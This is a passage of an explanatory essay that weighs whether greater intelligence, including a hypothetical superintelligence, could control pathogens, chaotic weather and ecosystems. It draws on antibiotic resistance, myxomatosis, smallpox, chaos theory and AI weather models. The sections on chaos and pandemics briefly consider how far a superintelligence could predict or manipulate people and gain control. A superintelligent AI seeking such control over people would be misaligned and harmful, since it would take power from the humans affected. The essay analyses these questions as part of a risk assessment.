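Large numbers make step 2 likely. If one bacterium in 100 million carries a protective variant, an infection of ten billion bacteria contains about a hundred carriers before the patient takes the first pill, so resistance doesn't require any bacterium to understand how the drug kills.

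Doctors can counter this by giving two drugs at once. If protection against the second drug is equally rare and arises independently, only one bacterium in ten million billion will survive both, and an infection of that size will almost certainly contain none. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together.

Gonorrhoea can quickly become resistant to new drugs. Regulators recently approved zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, the first new classes of drug against the infection in over thirty years. Melis Anahtar, a physician and researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, thinks resistance to both is nearly certain if doctors use them widely. In Technology Networks' *AI Identifies New Compounds To Combat Drug-Resistant Gonorrhea*, she says that resistance to earlier first-choice drugs repeatedly developed within five to ten years.

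An audience member at a March 2026 webinar concluded that bacteria will "always outsmart us/AI". "Always" may be too strong, because the speakers' written answers in *Journal Club* (Paterson, Anahtar and Scangarella-Oman, 2026) explain that gepotidacin inhibits two bacterial enzymes in a balanced way, which makes resistance less likely to develop. "Outsmart" is also misleading, since selection only multiplies whatever happens to survive. Intelligence does not necessarily gain the advantage over time, though, because each year the drug is used also gives bacteria another year to evolve resistance.

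### The toll of resistance

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated the deaths from resistance in 204 countries and territories. In 2021, 1.14 million fewer people would have died (with a range of 1.00 to 1.28 million) if every resistant infection had instead been treatable with the usual drugs, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not happened at all. The smaller number measures the harm done by resistance itself. For many countries, the researchers had little or no data and relied on statistical models.

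They expect the smaller number to rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050. The WHO still used their forecast in November 2026, when it warned of up to 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Antibiotiques*, 2026). People still cite an older forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, but it comes from a review that began in 2014 and acknowledged that its estimates were broad-brush.

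Bacteria are becoming more resistant to antibiotics. According to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a statement carried by the Pan American Health Organization, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose to over 40 percent of the antibiotics the WHO monitors, typically by 5 to 15 percent a year.

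In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now counts more than 9.7 million resistant infections and 50,000 deaths a year, up from 2.8 million and 35,000 in its 2019 report. Some of that increase may not be real, because the CDC has changed its methods since then, as PhillyVoice notes in *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026).

Medicine has made progress in some age groups. Naghavi and colleagues found that deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by over 80 percent among people aged 70 and older. They credit the fall to measures such as vaccines and clean water, which prevent resistant infections along with other ones.

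Researchers forecast that better care for severe infections and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large and troublesome group, could prevent about 11 million. The two totals may not cover exactly the same deaths, but the gap is large. People can evidently prevent many deaths without stopping bacteria from evolving.

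### Antibiotics found with AI

New drugs would still help, but the large companies are developing fewer of them. *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (Sabiiti, 2026) reports that their antibiotic projects fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026. The search for antibiotics is therefore a good test of what more cognitive ability would achieve, because AI systems can examine far more molecules than chemists can.

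In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a neural network to search chemical libraries and found halicin, the first well-known antibiotic discovered with AI. It kills a wide range of bacteria by collapsing the voltage across their membranes. Later AI systems designed molecules that no library contained. Technology Networks describes in *AI-Designed Antibiotics Show Promise Against Drug-Resistant Bacteria* how researchers developed one of these, NG1, to treat gonorrhoea. They began with about 45 million chemical fragments, picked a promising one and generated some 7 million molecules around it. They shortlisted 1,000, chose 80 for possible synthesis and managed to make two, including NG1, which worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea in mice. Another designed compound, DN1, cleared a resistant skin infection in mice.

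*Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*, from MIT's Antibiotics-AI Project, reports that the project has discovered or designed nine new antibiotics with AI after searching more than 70 billion molecules by computer. AI also helps with later steps. *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, from MIT CSAIL, reports that researchers found enterololin, a compound that spares most gut bacteria, by ordinary screening and then used AI to predict how it works.

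By late 2026, however, almost all of this work was still limited to laboratory and animal tests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, an October 2026 review, searched trial registries and found no prospective trials in AI-assisted antibiotic discovery. It concluded that no antibiotic discovered by AI had yet substantially affected antimicrobial resistance worldwide. Six years after its discovery, halicin was still in development at Phare Bio, a non-profit. A startup did give one patient an AI-designed virus that attacks bacteria, but The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* reports that the company had not disclosed the outcome.

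Slow progress is normal for new drugs. In a viewpoint for the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP, 2026), Akhila Kosaraju writes that typically only one or two of every 10,000 initial compounds become approved drugs, and that a compound entering human trials has about a one in ten chance of approval. Kosaraju, who runs Phare Bio and so has an interest in the matter, hopes AI will improve these odds by predicting toxicity and other problems early, but says there is little good data to train such models on.

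A smarter search also leaves some obstacles in place. The gonorrhoea model that Anahtar worked on does not predict whether bacteria will become resistant to a compound, so her team has to test that in the laboratory. A new antibiotic earns little, partly because doctors hold it in reserve to slow resistance. If firms abandon useful drugs because they cannot sell enough of them, finding more molecules will be of limited help. So far AI has sped up the first step, finding molecules, but it is too early to know how much that will matter for patients.

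### The myxoma virus in Australia

People have also tried to use a pathogen to control a pest. In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia to control European rabbits, which had become a serious pest there. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes the release of the virus in south-eastern Australia. Between March and November, scientists infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, as they expected from earlier trials. In December it reappeared and swept across much of the south-east, on a scale nobody had predicted.

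The original strain of myxoma virus killed about 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Within two years, slightly milder strains that killed 90 to 99 percent had become dominant, even though people kept releasing the deadlier ones. A strain that killed 90 percent would leave 100 of every 1,000 infected rabbits alive, compared with two for the original strain.

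The change occurred because mosquitoes carry the virus from the skin of one living rabbit to the next, so they have more days to pick up a strain that kills its host slowly. But very mild strains spread less, because the rabbit's immune system brings them under control. Strains of intermediate severity therefore spread the most.

The rabbits also changed, because those with some inherited resistance were more likely to survive and breed. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) uses infection trials to trace this resistance over 45 years. It rose quickly at first, stayed level for ten years and then rose quickly again after people introduced European rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. A separate release of the virus in France spread across Europe, where both virus and rabbits changed in much the same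 way.

By most accounts the Australian release was still a success for farmers, since it cut the number of rabbits drastically for years, though it did not eradicate them. The scientists had a clear aim and a virus that killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but both the virus and the rabbits evolved after 1950. When people use a living thing as a tool, selection continues to act after they release it.

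### Smallpox and COVID-19

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence on the other side. The disease killed about three in ten of those who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. In 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching it, the WHO intensified its campaign to eradicate it. Health workers looked for outbreaks, isolated the sick and vaccinated the people around them, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

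Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated from nature. It was an unusually good target because it infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to find, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection against a virus that changed slowly. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, so the scientific idea preceded eradication by almost two centuries. For most of that time, the world lacked a heat-stable vaccine and the organisation to reach every village, which came to include cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

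Scientists responded much faster to COVID-19. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. The speed depended on decades of earlier research, governments that paid for doses in advance, and a virus so common that trials quickly had enough cases to judge whether the vaccines worked.

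Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines differ widely, but even the lowest figure here is above one million. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million allowing for unreported deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4 million) for the whole period to 2024, because they assumed that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective.

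Scientists designed the vaccine in days, but most of what determined the death toll afterwards happened outside the laboratory. The pandemic still killed millions after the vaccines existed. Many poor countries waited months for doses, and many people elsewhere refused them. The virus also changed, and the Omicron variant, which appeared in late 2021, infected vaccinated people easily, although vaccination still protected well against severe illness.

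### Why pathogens have not ended humanity

Selection favours the strains that leave the most copies, and killing the host matters only so far as it affects copying. A strain gains nothing from exterminating its hosts, but selection has no foresight, so it would not prevent this. What mainly protects people is that an epidemic runs short of people to infect. As more people die or become immune, each case infects fewer others, and transmission usually stops before it reaches everyone.

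Pathogens do not necessarily become mild; smallpox, for example, stayed lethal for centuries. Kerr and colleagues cite work by May and Anderson, who showed that a peaceful balance between pathogen and host can be expected only if killing the host does not affect how well or how long the pathogen spreads. Where severity and spread are linked, the result depends on the details of the link, and myxomatosis remained deadly.

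A pathogen can also wipe out one species while it survives in another. A fungal skin disease has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because other amphibians carry it without dying. Humans are harder to eliminate than a frog species that lives in a single valley. *Extinction of the human species* states that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

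In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derive a limit on the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost ruled out. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. The limit covers all natural causes combined, including unidentified diseases, because the method uses only the length of survival.

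Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. The researchers modelled this bias and found that it usually makes little difference. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and so would have a short history. The bias becomes serious only if science was very unlikely to arise early, which they consider implausible. Their limit also agrees with the extinction rates of other mammals.

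The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or declined, and modern travel may have made natural diseases more dangerous by spreading them worldwide. Even so, anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by as much as 870 if one counts the survival of the whole genus *Homo*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Their method cannot show that the risk from an engineered disease or from AI is low, because neither was part of those 200,000 years.

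### Necessity, sufficiency and increase

Pathogens refute NECESSITY, the claim that large-scale harm requires intelligence. Once the myxoma virus had taken hold, it needed only mosquitoes to spread through rabbits. This makes it a clearer counterexample than COVID-19, which owed much of its reach to ships, cities and aircraft built by intelligent beings.

The COVID-19 pandemic is real but limited evidence against SUFFICIENCY, the claim that enough intelligence secures control. In 2020, people knew the virus's full genetic sequence and wanted to stop it, yet about 15 million died within two years. A much more intelligent system might have detected the outbreak sooner or persuaded more people to accept a vaccine, but it would still have needed someone to produce and deliver the doses. Even if it could not have controlled the virus, it might have been able to defeat people, who are in some ways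 easier to harm than a virus is to contain.

Epidemics provide little evidence for or against INCREASE, the claim that more intelligence gives more control when other things are equal. The bacterium that caused the Black Death still exists, but doctors can now cure most cases with antibiotics if they start early. That ability came from accumulated knowledge, and from the laboratories, factories and clinics that put it to use, rather than from better brains. No epidemic has provided a comparison between groups with the same knowledge and equipment but different cognitive ability.

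## Weather and the limits of prediction and control

Unlike pathogens, storms cannot evolve resistance to human intervention. Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern storms, and those laws do not change. Yet nobody can forecast a town's weather for a particular day three months ahead or stop a hurricane. The main obstacle to prediction is that small errors grow, and it is unclear how far greater intelligence could overcome this.

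### How small errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a computer simulation of the weather. To save time, he restarted it from the middle, typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had used the value 0.506127, but the printout showed only 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, but this difference of about one part in 4,000 grew until the two forecasts had nothing in common.

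Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that behave like this. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a layer of fluid heated from below to three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x is how fast the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The other letters are constants. Nothing in the equations is random, so identical starting states always lead to the same future. But Lorenz showed that motion like this, which stays within bounds and never repeats itself, is unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly can become very different. Since every real measurement contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the distant future may well be impossible. The phrase "butterfly effect" comes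 from a 1972 talk, described in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas.

Chaos is this exponential growth of small errors, which makes detailed prediction fail after a finite time. If an error starts at size δ and grows at the rate λ, its size after a time t is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

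t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a useful forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error δ, so large improvements in measurement extend it by relatively little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state twice as precisely adds one day, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds about ten.

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory guarantees that predictability will decay, but the rate has to come from models or observations. The familiar two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere.

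The real atmosphere is probably less predictable than the formula suggests, because λ is not constant. Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors grow faster than large ones. An error about one thundercloud can ruin the forecast for that cloud within about an hour, then spread to larger weather systems. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. So each time observers halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they gain only 0.63 times as much forecast time as from the previous halving. The sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … never exceeds about 2.7, so the forecast horizon stays finite however fine the measurements become. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

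### A pinball between three disks

AI Impacts uses a simplified game of pinball to show how quickly chaos makes precise prediction impossible. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, the ball hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so after the ball crosses the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

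An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit a disk in the centre might miss it altogether. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5 for each bounce. Taking the radius of a disk as the largest tolerable error gives the following horizons:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
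| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |
| 0.0001 nanometres | 16.2 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one before it and adds only about four bounces. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle alone would allow a little over 20 bounces. But the ten or so extra bounces require knowing the starting position more than ten million times as precisely, so even large gains in precision still add few bounces.

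### The argument against omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They begin with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. It would know both the past and the future with certainty. If the world were predictable in this way, a sufficiently intelligent system could excel at almost anything.

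Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power that is still subject to the laws of physics. Their argument has four steps:

1. Planning depends on predicting what will happen.
2. Some uncertainty always remains, from imprecise instruments, imperfect theories, rounding, outside disturbances, and thermal and quantum noise.
3. In a chaotic system this uncertainty grows exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time, whoever is predicting.
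4. Tasks that need such predictions therefore have a low ceiling, and extra intelligence soon stops helping.

Intelligence may still help in predicting chaotic systems. People can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

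Heninger and Johnson also extend the argument to people. They think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. Manipulation also often works without precise prediction. For example, a fraudster who emails a million people cannot predict who will reply, but can count on a few replies.

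The third step of the argument is well established. The fourth is true, but it matters for AI only if the tasks that bring power depend on detailed predictions of chaotic systems. Weather forecasting depends on such predictions as much as any task does, so recent progress there is a useful test of how much prediction can improve before it reaches its limit.

### What AI has added to weather forecasting

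Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a grid. The newer AI models are mostly neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A network learns to predict the state of the global atmosphere about 6 to 24 hours later from its current state, and forecasters feed the output back in to look further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 these models outperformed the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

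Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of data. The AI models evidently found regularities that these experts did not expect a program to find. But they have not extended the range of useful forecasts very far. By a common standard, the AI model Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for about nine days. AI models also struggle with extreme weather unlike anything in their training data.

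Researchers have tested whether errors grow in these models as they do in the atmosphere, because the models' success might suggest that the two-week limit was a mistake. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran sets of forecasts from starting points that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. The forecasts diverged extremely fast at first in ICON, a detailed physics-based model, but slowly in Pangu-Weather, at almost the same rate as forecasts that started with large errors. After three days, the variance in wind between forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

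Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small initial differences grew rapidly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when they ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

ICON's results show both kinds of limit. As the researchers reduced the starting uncertainty from today's level to a tenth of it, the forecast horizon grew with the logarithm of the precision, as the formula predicts. Each further reduction extended the horizon by less, and it levelled off at about 12 to 13 days, though the exact number depends on how much error a user will accept. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and found that these are also poor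 at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors, although their errors do spread to larger scales over time.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the AI models' accuracy and their missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. When they continuously ran the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time, small errors grew quickly, much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Part of that gap may arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can introduce new errors. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they trained 12 networks of identical design on a simpler system. Networks trained on complete data made errors about seven times as large in forecasting the large-scale variables as those trained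 on the coarsest data. The AI models apparently forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale turbulence without simulating the turbulence itself.

### Experiments that suggest a longer horizon

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit directly. They asked whether any starting state, close to the measured one, would have led the AI model GraphCast to a good forecast of weeks of weather that had already happened. Their procedure was as follows:

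1. Run GraphCast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a past date.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and adjust all of them slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat many times, gradually extending the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 cases with more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days. The adjustments were about the size of the errors in ordinary weather measurements.

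This was possible only with hindsight, because the method requires knowing the weather that it then "forecasts". Vonich and Hakim offer no way to find such starting states in advance. They argue that the states exist and that the large-scale atmosphere may therefore be predictable for about a month, perhaps because small errors affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

The adjustments could also be compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted the model instead of the starting state. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the forecast error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from adjusting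 the starting state. The size of the improvement therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They now say they are less certain of their interpretation of the 30-day result, because some of the gain may be overfitting, meaning that the procedure fits one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

Part of the improvement seems real. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting state only if they helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21 percent over the ten days, compared with 14 percent without that condition. But the two models could share faults. The evidence does not rule out a forecast horizon longer than two weeks, but even 30-day forecasts would not show where next year's hurricanes will go.

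### Planning around chaos

The most common reply to arguments like Heninger and Johnson's is that they would also rule out much of what humans have achieved. Chaos limits human prediction too, yet humans have built cities, eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities that a more intelligent system could exploit. Chaos theory gives no reason to think humans have done so, and the AI weather models found some regularities that experts had missed.

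A planner can also avoid plans that depend on unpredictable facts. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and keep it away from the parts of the board where it bounces chaotically. Similarly, a farmer who cannot forecast next summer's rain can dig a reservoir. The reservoir takes land and money that a farmer with perfect foresight could use elsewhere, but it doesn't require predicting the weather.

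Many plans can also adjust as events unfold. In the formula, each new measurement makes δ small again, and the error has to start growing from there. An airline pilot doesn't know the winds over the Atlantic exactly, but corrects the course every few minutes and lands at the right airport. This works only while the pilot can still observe and act. If the instruments fail, or the corrections come more slowly than the errors grow, the plan depends on the original forecast again. Politics and business can also be unpredictable over long periods, for reasons besides chaos.

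In a contest, chaos limits both sides, and a small advantage in prediction may be enough to win. Allied forecasters expected a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Normandy landings went ahead on 6 June 1944. German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defences, had gone home to Germany. The Allies' advantage came largely from their weather stations and ships in the Atlantic rather than from cleverer forecasters. Neither side could have forecast the weather a month ahead. Chaos therefore counts against SUFFICIENCY, at least where the outcome depends on a long, detailed forecast, but it gives little reason to doubt DECISIVENESS.

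### Steering a chaotic system

Chaos can even make control easier, because a tiny, well-chosen push can have large effects later. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a method for exploiting this. A chaotic system typically has many repeating cycles that it could follow but never stays on, because the slightest error carries it away. The operator chooses one of these cycles, waits until the system wanders close to it, and then slightly changes a setting so that the next step brings the system back towards the cycle. The operator then repeats the measurement and correction.

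A toy model of an animal population shows how little effort it can take to control a chaotic system. Let x be this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and let next year's value be r·x(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. With r = 3.9, the population fluctuates chaotically. A population at exactly x = 0.7436 would stay there, but a small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year, alternating between above and below that value. A deviation of 0.001 would become about 0.1 in seven years.

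Suppose a manager can adjust r slightly, for example by providing more food. Near the constant value, raising r by a small amount c raises the next year's population by about 0.19c. To cancel a deviation e, the manager needs c = 1.9e/0.19, or about 10e. A deviation of 0.001 requires raising r by 0.01, or about a quarter of one percent. With a small correction every year, the population stays almost constant, and the manager never needs to forecast more than one year ahead. Experimenters soon used the method on a metal ribbon vibrating in a magnetic field.

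Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun brought the idea closer to weather forecasting in 2022 in what they called a control simulation experiment. One run of Lorenz's three equations represents nature, and the controller receives only observations with errors, as a weather service does. A plot of the system looks like a butterfly, and the state circles in one wing for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. The controller tries to keep it in one wing. It runs many slightly different forecasts, and if some of them switch wings, it uses the difference between those forecasts and the others to choose a small push. Miyoshi and Sun found that pushes of less than 3 percent of the observation error were enough when the forecasts extended far enough ahead.

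*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeats Miyoshi and Sun's experiment and adds a method that, unlike theirs, does not require artificially widening the spread of forecasts. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 keep a Lorenz system away from an unwanted state even though random disturbances can reach 0.080. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) describes a controller that keeps an eight-variable system close to its original behaviour after the force driving it changes.

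The atmosphere is far harder to control than any of these systems. Even the coarse version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has 10.8 million adjustable numbers in its starting state. The controllers in these simulations can change a variable by exactly the right amount, but people cannot do that to the wind over half an ocean. A controller of real weather would also need to know which change to make, and the same sensitivity that lets a small change have a large effect would magnify any error about the current state of the air. In the early 2000s, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman and colleagues calculated changes that would have steered a simulated Hurricane Iniki away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai, but the changes covered a vast area, and nobody had a machine that could produce them.

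### Attempts to change real weather

People tried to weaken hurricanes decades before anyone had worked out how to control chaos. In October 1947 an American team dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was moving out to sea. The storm turned around and hit Georgia. Many people blamed the experiment, although later analysis indicated that the storm had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. The experiment's effect was hard to determine without an identical, untreated storm for comparison.

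The same problem affected Project Stormfury, which the United States government ran from 1962 to 1983. Its scientists planned to drop silver iodide into the clouds just outside the ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's eye. They expected the silver iodide to freeze water that was still liquid below its freezing point, releasing heat that would help a new, wider ring of clouds replace the old one. Air spiralling inwards spins faster as it nears the centre, like a skater pulling in her arms, so a wider ring should have slower winds.

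Between 1961 and 1971, aircraft seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent. In Hurricane Debbie in 1969, they fell by about 30 percent after the first day of seeding, recovered the next day, when there was no seeding, and fell again after a second day of seeding. The idea was reasonable and the results were encouraging, but the changes were probably natural. Later observations showed that hurricanes often replace one ring of clouds with a wider one on their own, and that they contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect.

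Seeding works better on a smaller scale. In Idaho in 2017, researchers used radar to watch snow form along the paths of aircraft that had released silver iodide. But this depends on suitable clouds, and the extra snow is modest. A hurricane releases heat at well over a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity, so overpowering one is not feasible. Steering it would require finding places where a small push has a large and predictable effect. A Japanese government research programme aims to make extreme weather less destructive by 2050 with this kind of intervention. A superintelligence might find better places to push than people can, but it would still need far more detailed measurements of the air and some means of acting on it.

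### Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has greatly reduced deaths from tropical cyclones without weakening the storms. Much of its coast is low and flat, and most of the deaths in its worst cyclones came from the storm surge, the seawater that the wind drives ashore.

| Cyclone | Estimated deaths in what is now Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000–500,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 140,000 |
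| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400–4,200 |
| Amphan, 2020 | Fewer than 30 |

The population more than doubled over this period. The comparison is rough because the storms differed in strength, where they came ashore (Amphan made landfall in neighbouring India) and whether they arrived at high tide. But those differences are unlikely to explain a fall of this size.

After the 1970 disaster, the government and the Red Crescent set up a Cyclone Preparedness Programme. By 2020 it had about 76,000 volunteers, who pass on warnings with flags, megaphones and visits to people's homes. The country also built thousands of raised concrete shelters, and embankments to hold back the sea. Before Amphan arrived, the authorities moved more than two million people to safety.

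Better forecasts were essential to this, but they only had to reach a few days ahead, well within the limits that chaos sets. Forecasts also save few lives if nobody acts on them. In May 2008, less than six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 people in neighboring Myanmar. Indian meteorologists had warned Myanmar's government two days in advance, but the warnings that reached people in the Irrawaddy Delta were weak, there were few shelters, and no large evacuation took place.

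Bangladesh has had less success protecting property. Cyclones still destroy houses, flood fields with salt water and kill livestock, because two days' warning is enough time for a family to reach a shelter but not to move a farm.

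## Ecosystems in which interventions backfire

An ecosystem responds to what people do to it because its species eat and compete with one another. If people remove one species, its prey multiply and its predators go hungry, and these changes affect other species. The result can harm the people who intervened, an effect called a counter-reaction. It can happen through changes in population size alone, without the genetic change involved when bacteria or rabbits evolve resistance.

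Adding a species can backfire too. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to reduce the beetles' numbers, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the native predators that tried to eat them.

### Killing a pest and its predators together

The best-understood counter-reaction began as a puzzle about fish. The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona had collected figures from the markets of Trieste, Venice and Fiume, and found that sharks and other predatory fish made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when there was little fishing. He asked the mathematician Vito Volterra for an explanation. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, described a prey species x and a predator y with two equations:

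dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply when nothing eats them, and b is how fast each predator removes them. The constant c is how well predators turn food into offspring, and m is the rate at which predators die without food.

The two populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Dividing the first equation by x gives the prey's per-capita growth rate, a − by. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this rate averages zero, and the average number of predators, y, is therefore a/b. The same step with the second equation gives an average of m/c for the prey. Oddly, each population's average depends only on the constants in the other's equation.

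Now suppose that a farmer's poison kills both species at a constant rate k. The prey's growth rate falls to a − k and the predators' death rate rises to m + k. The average number of prey therefore rises to (m + k)/c, and the average number of predators falls to (a − k)/b. This result is called the Volterra principle. If the prey is a pest, the poison leaves the farmer with more pests on average.

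The table uses a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.01 and m = 0.5, with k = 0.25 for the poison.

| Treatment | Average pests | Average predators |
|---|---|---|
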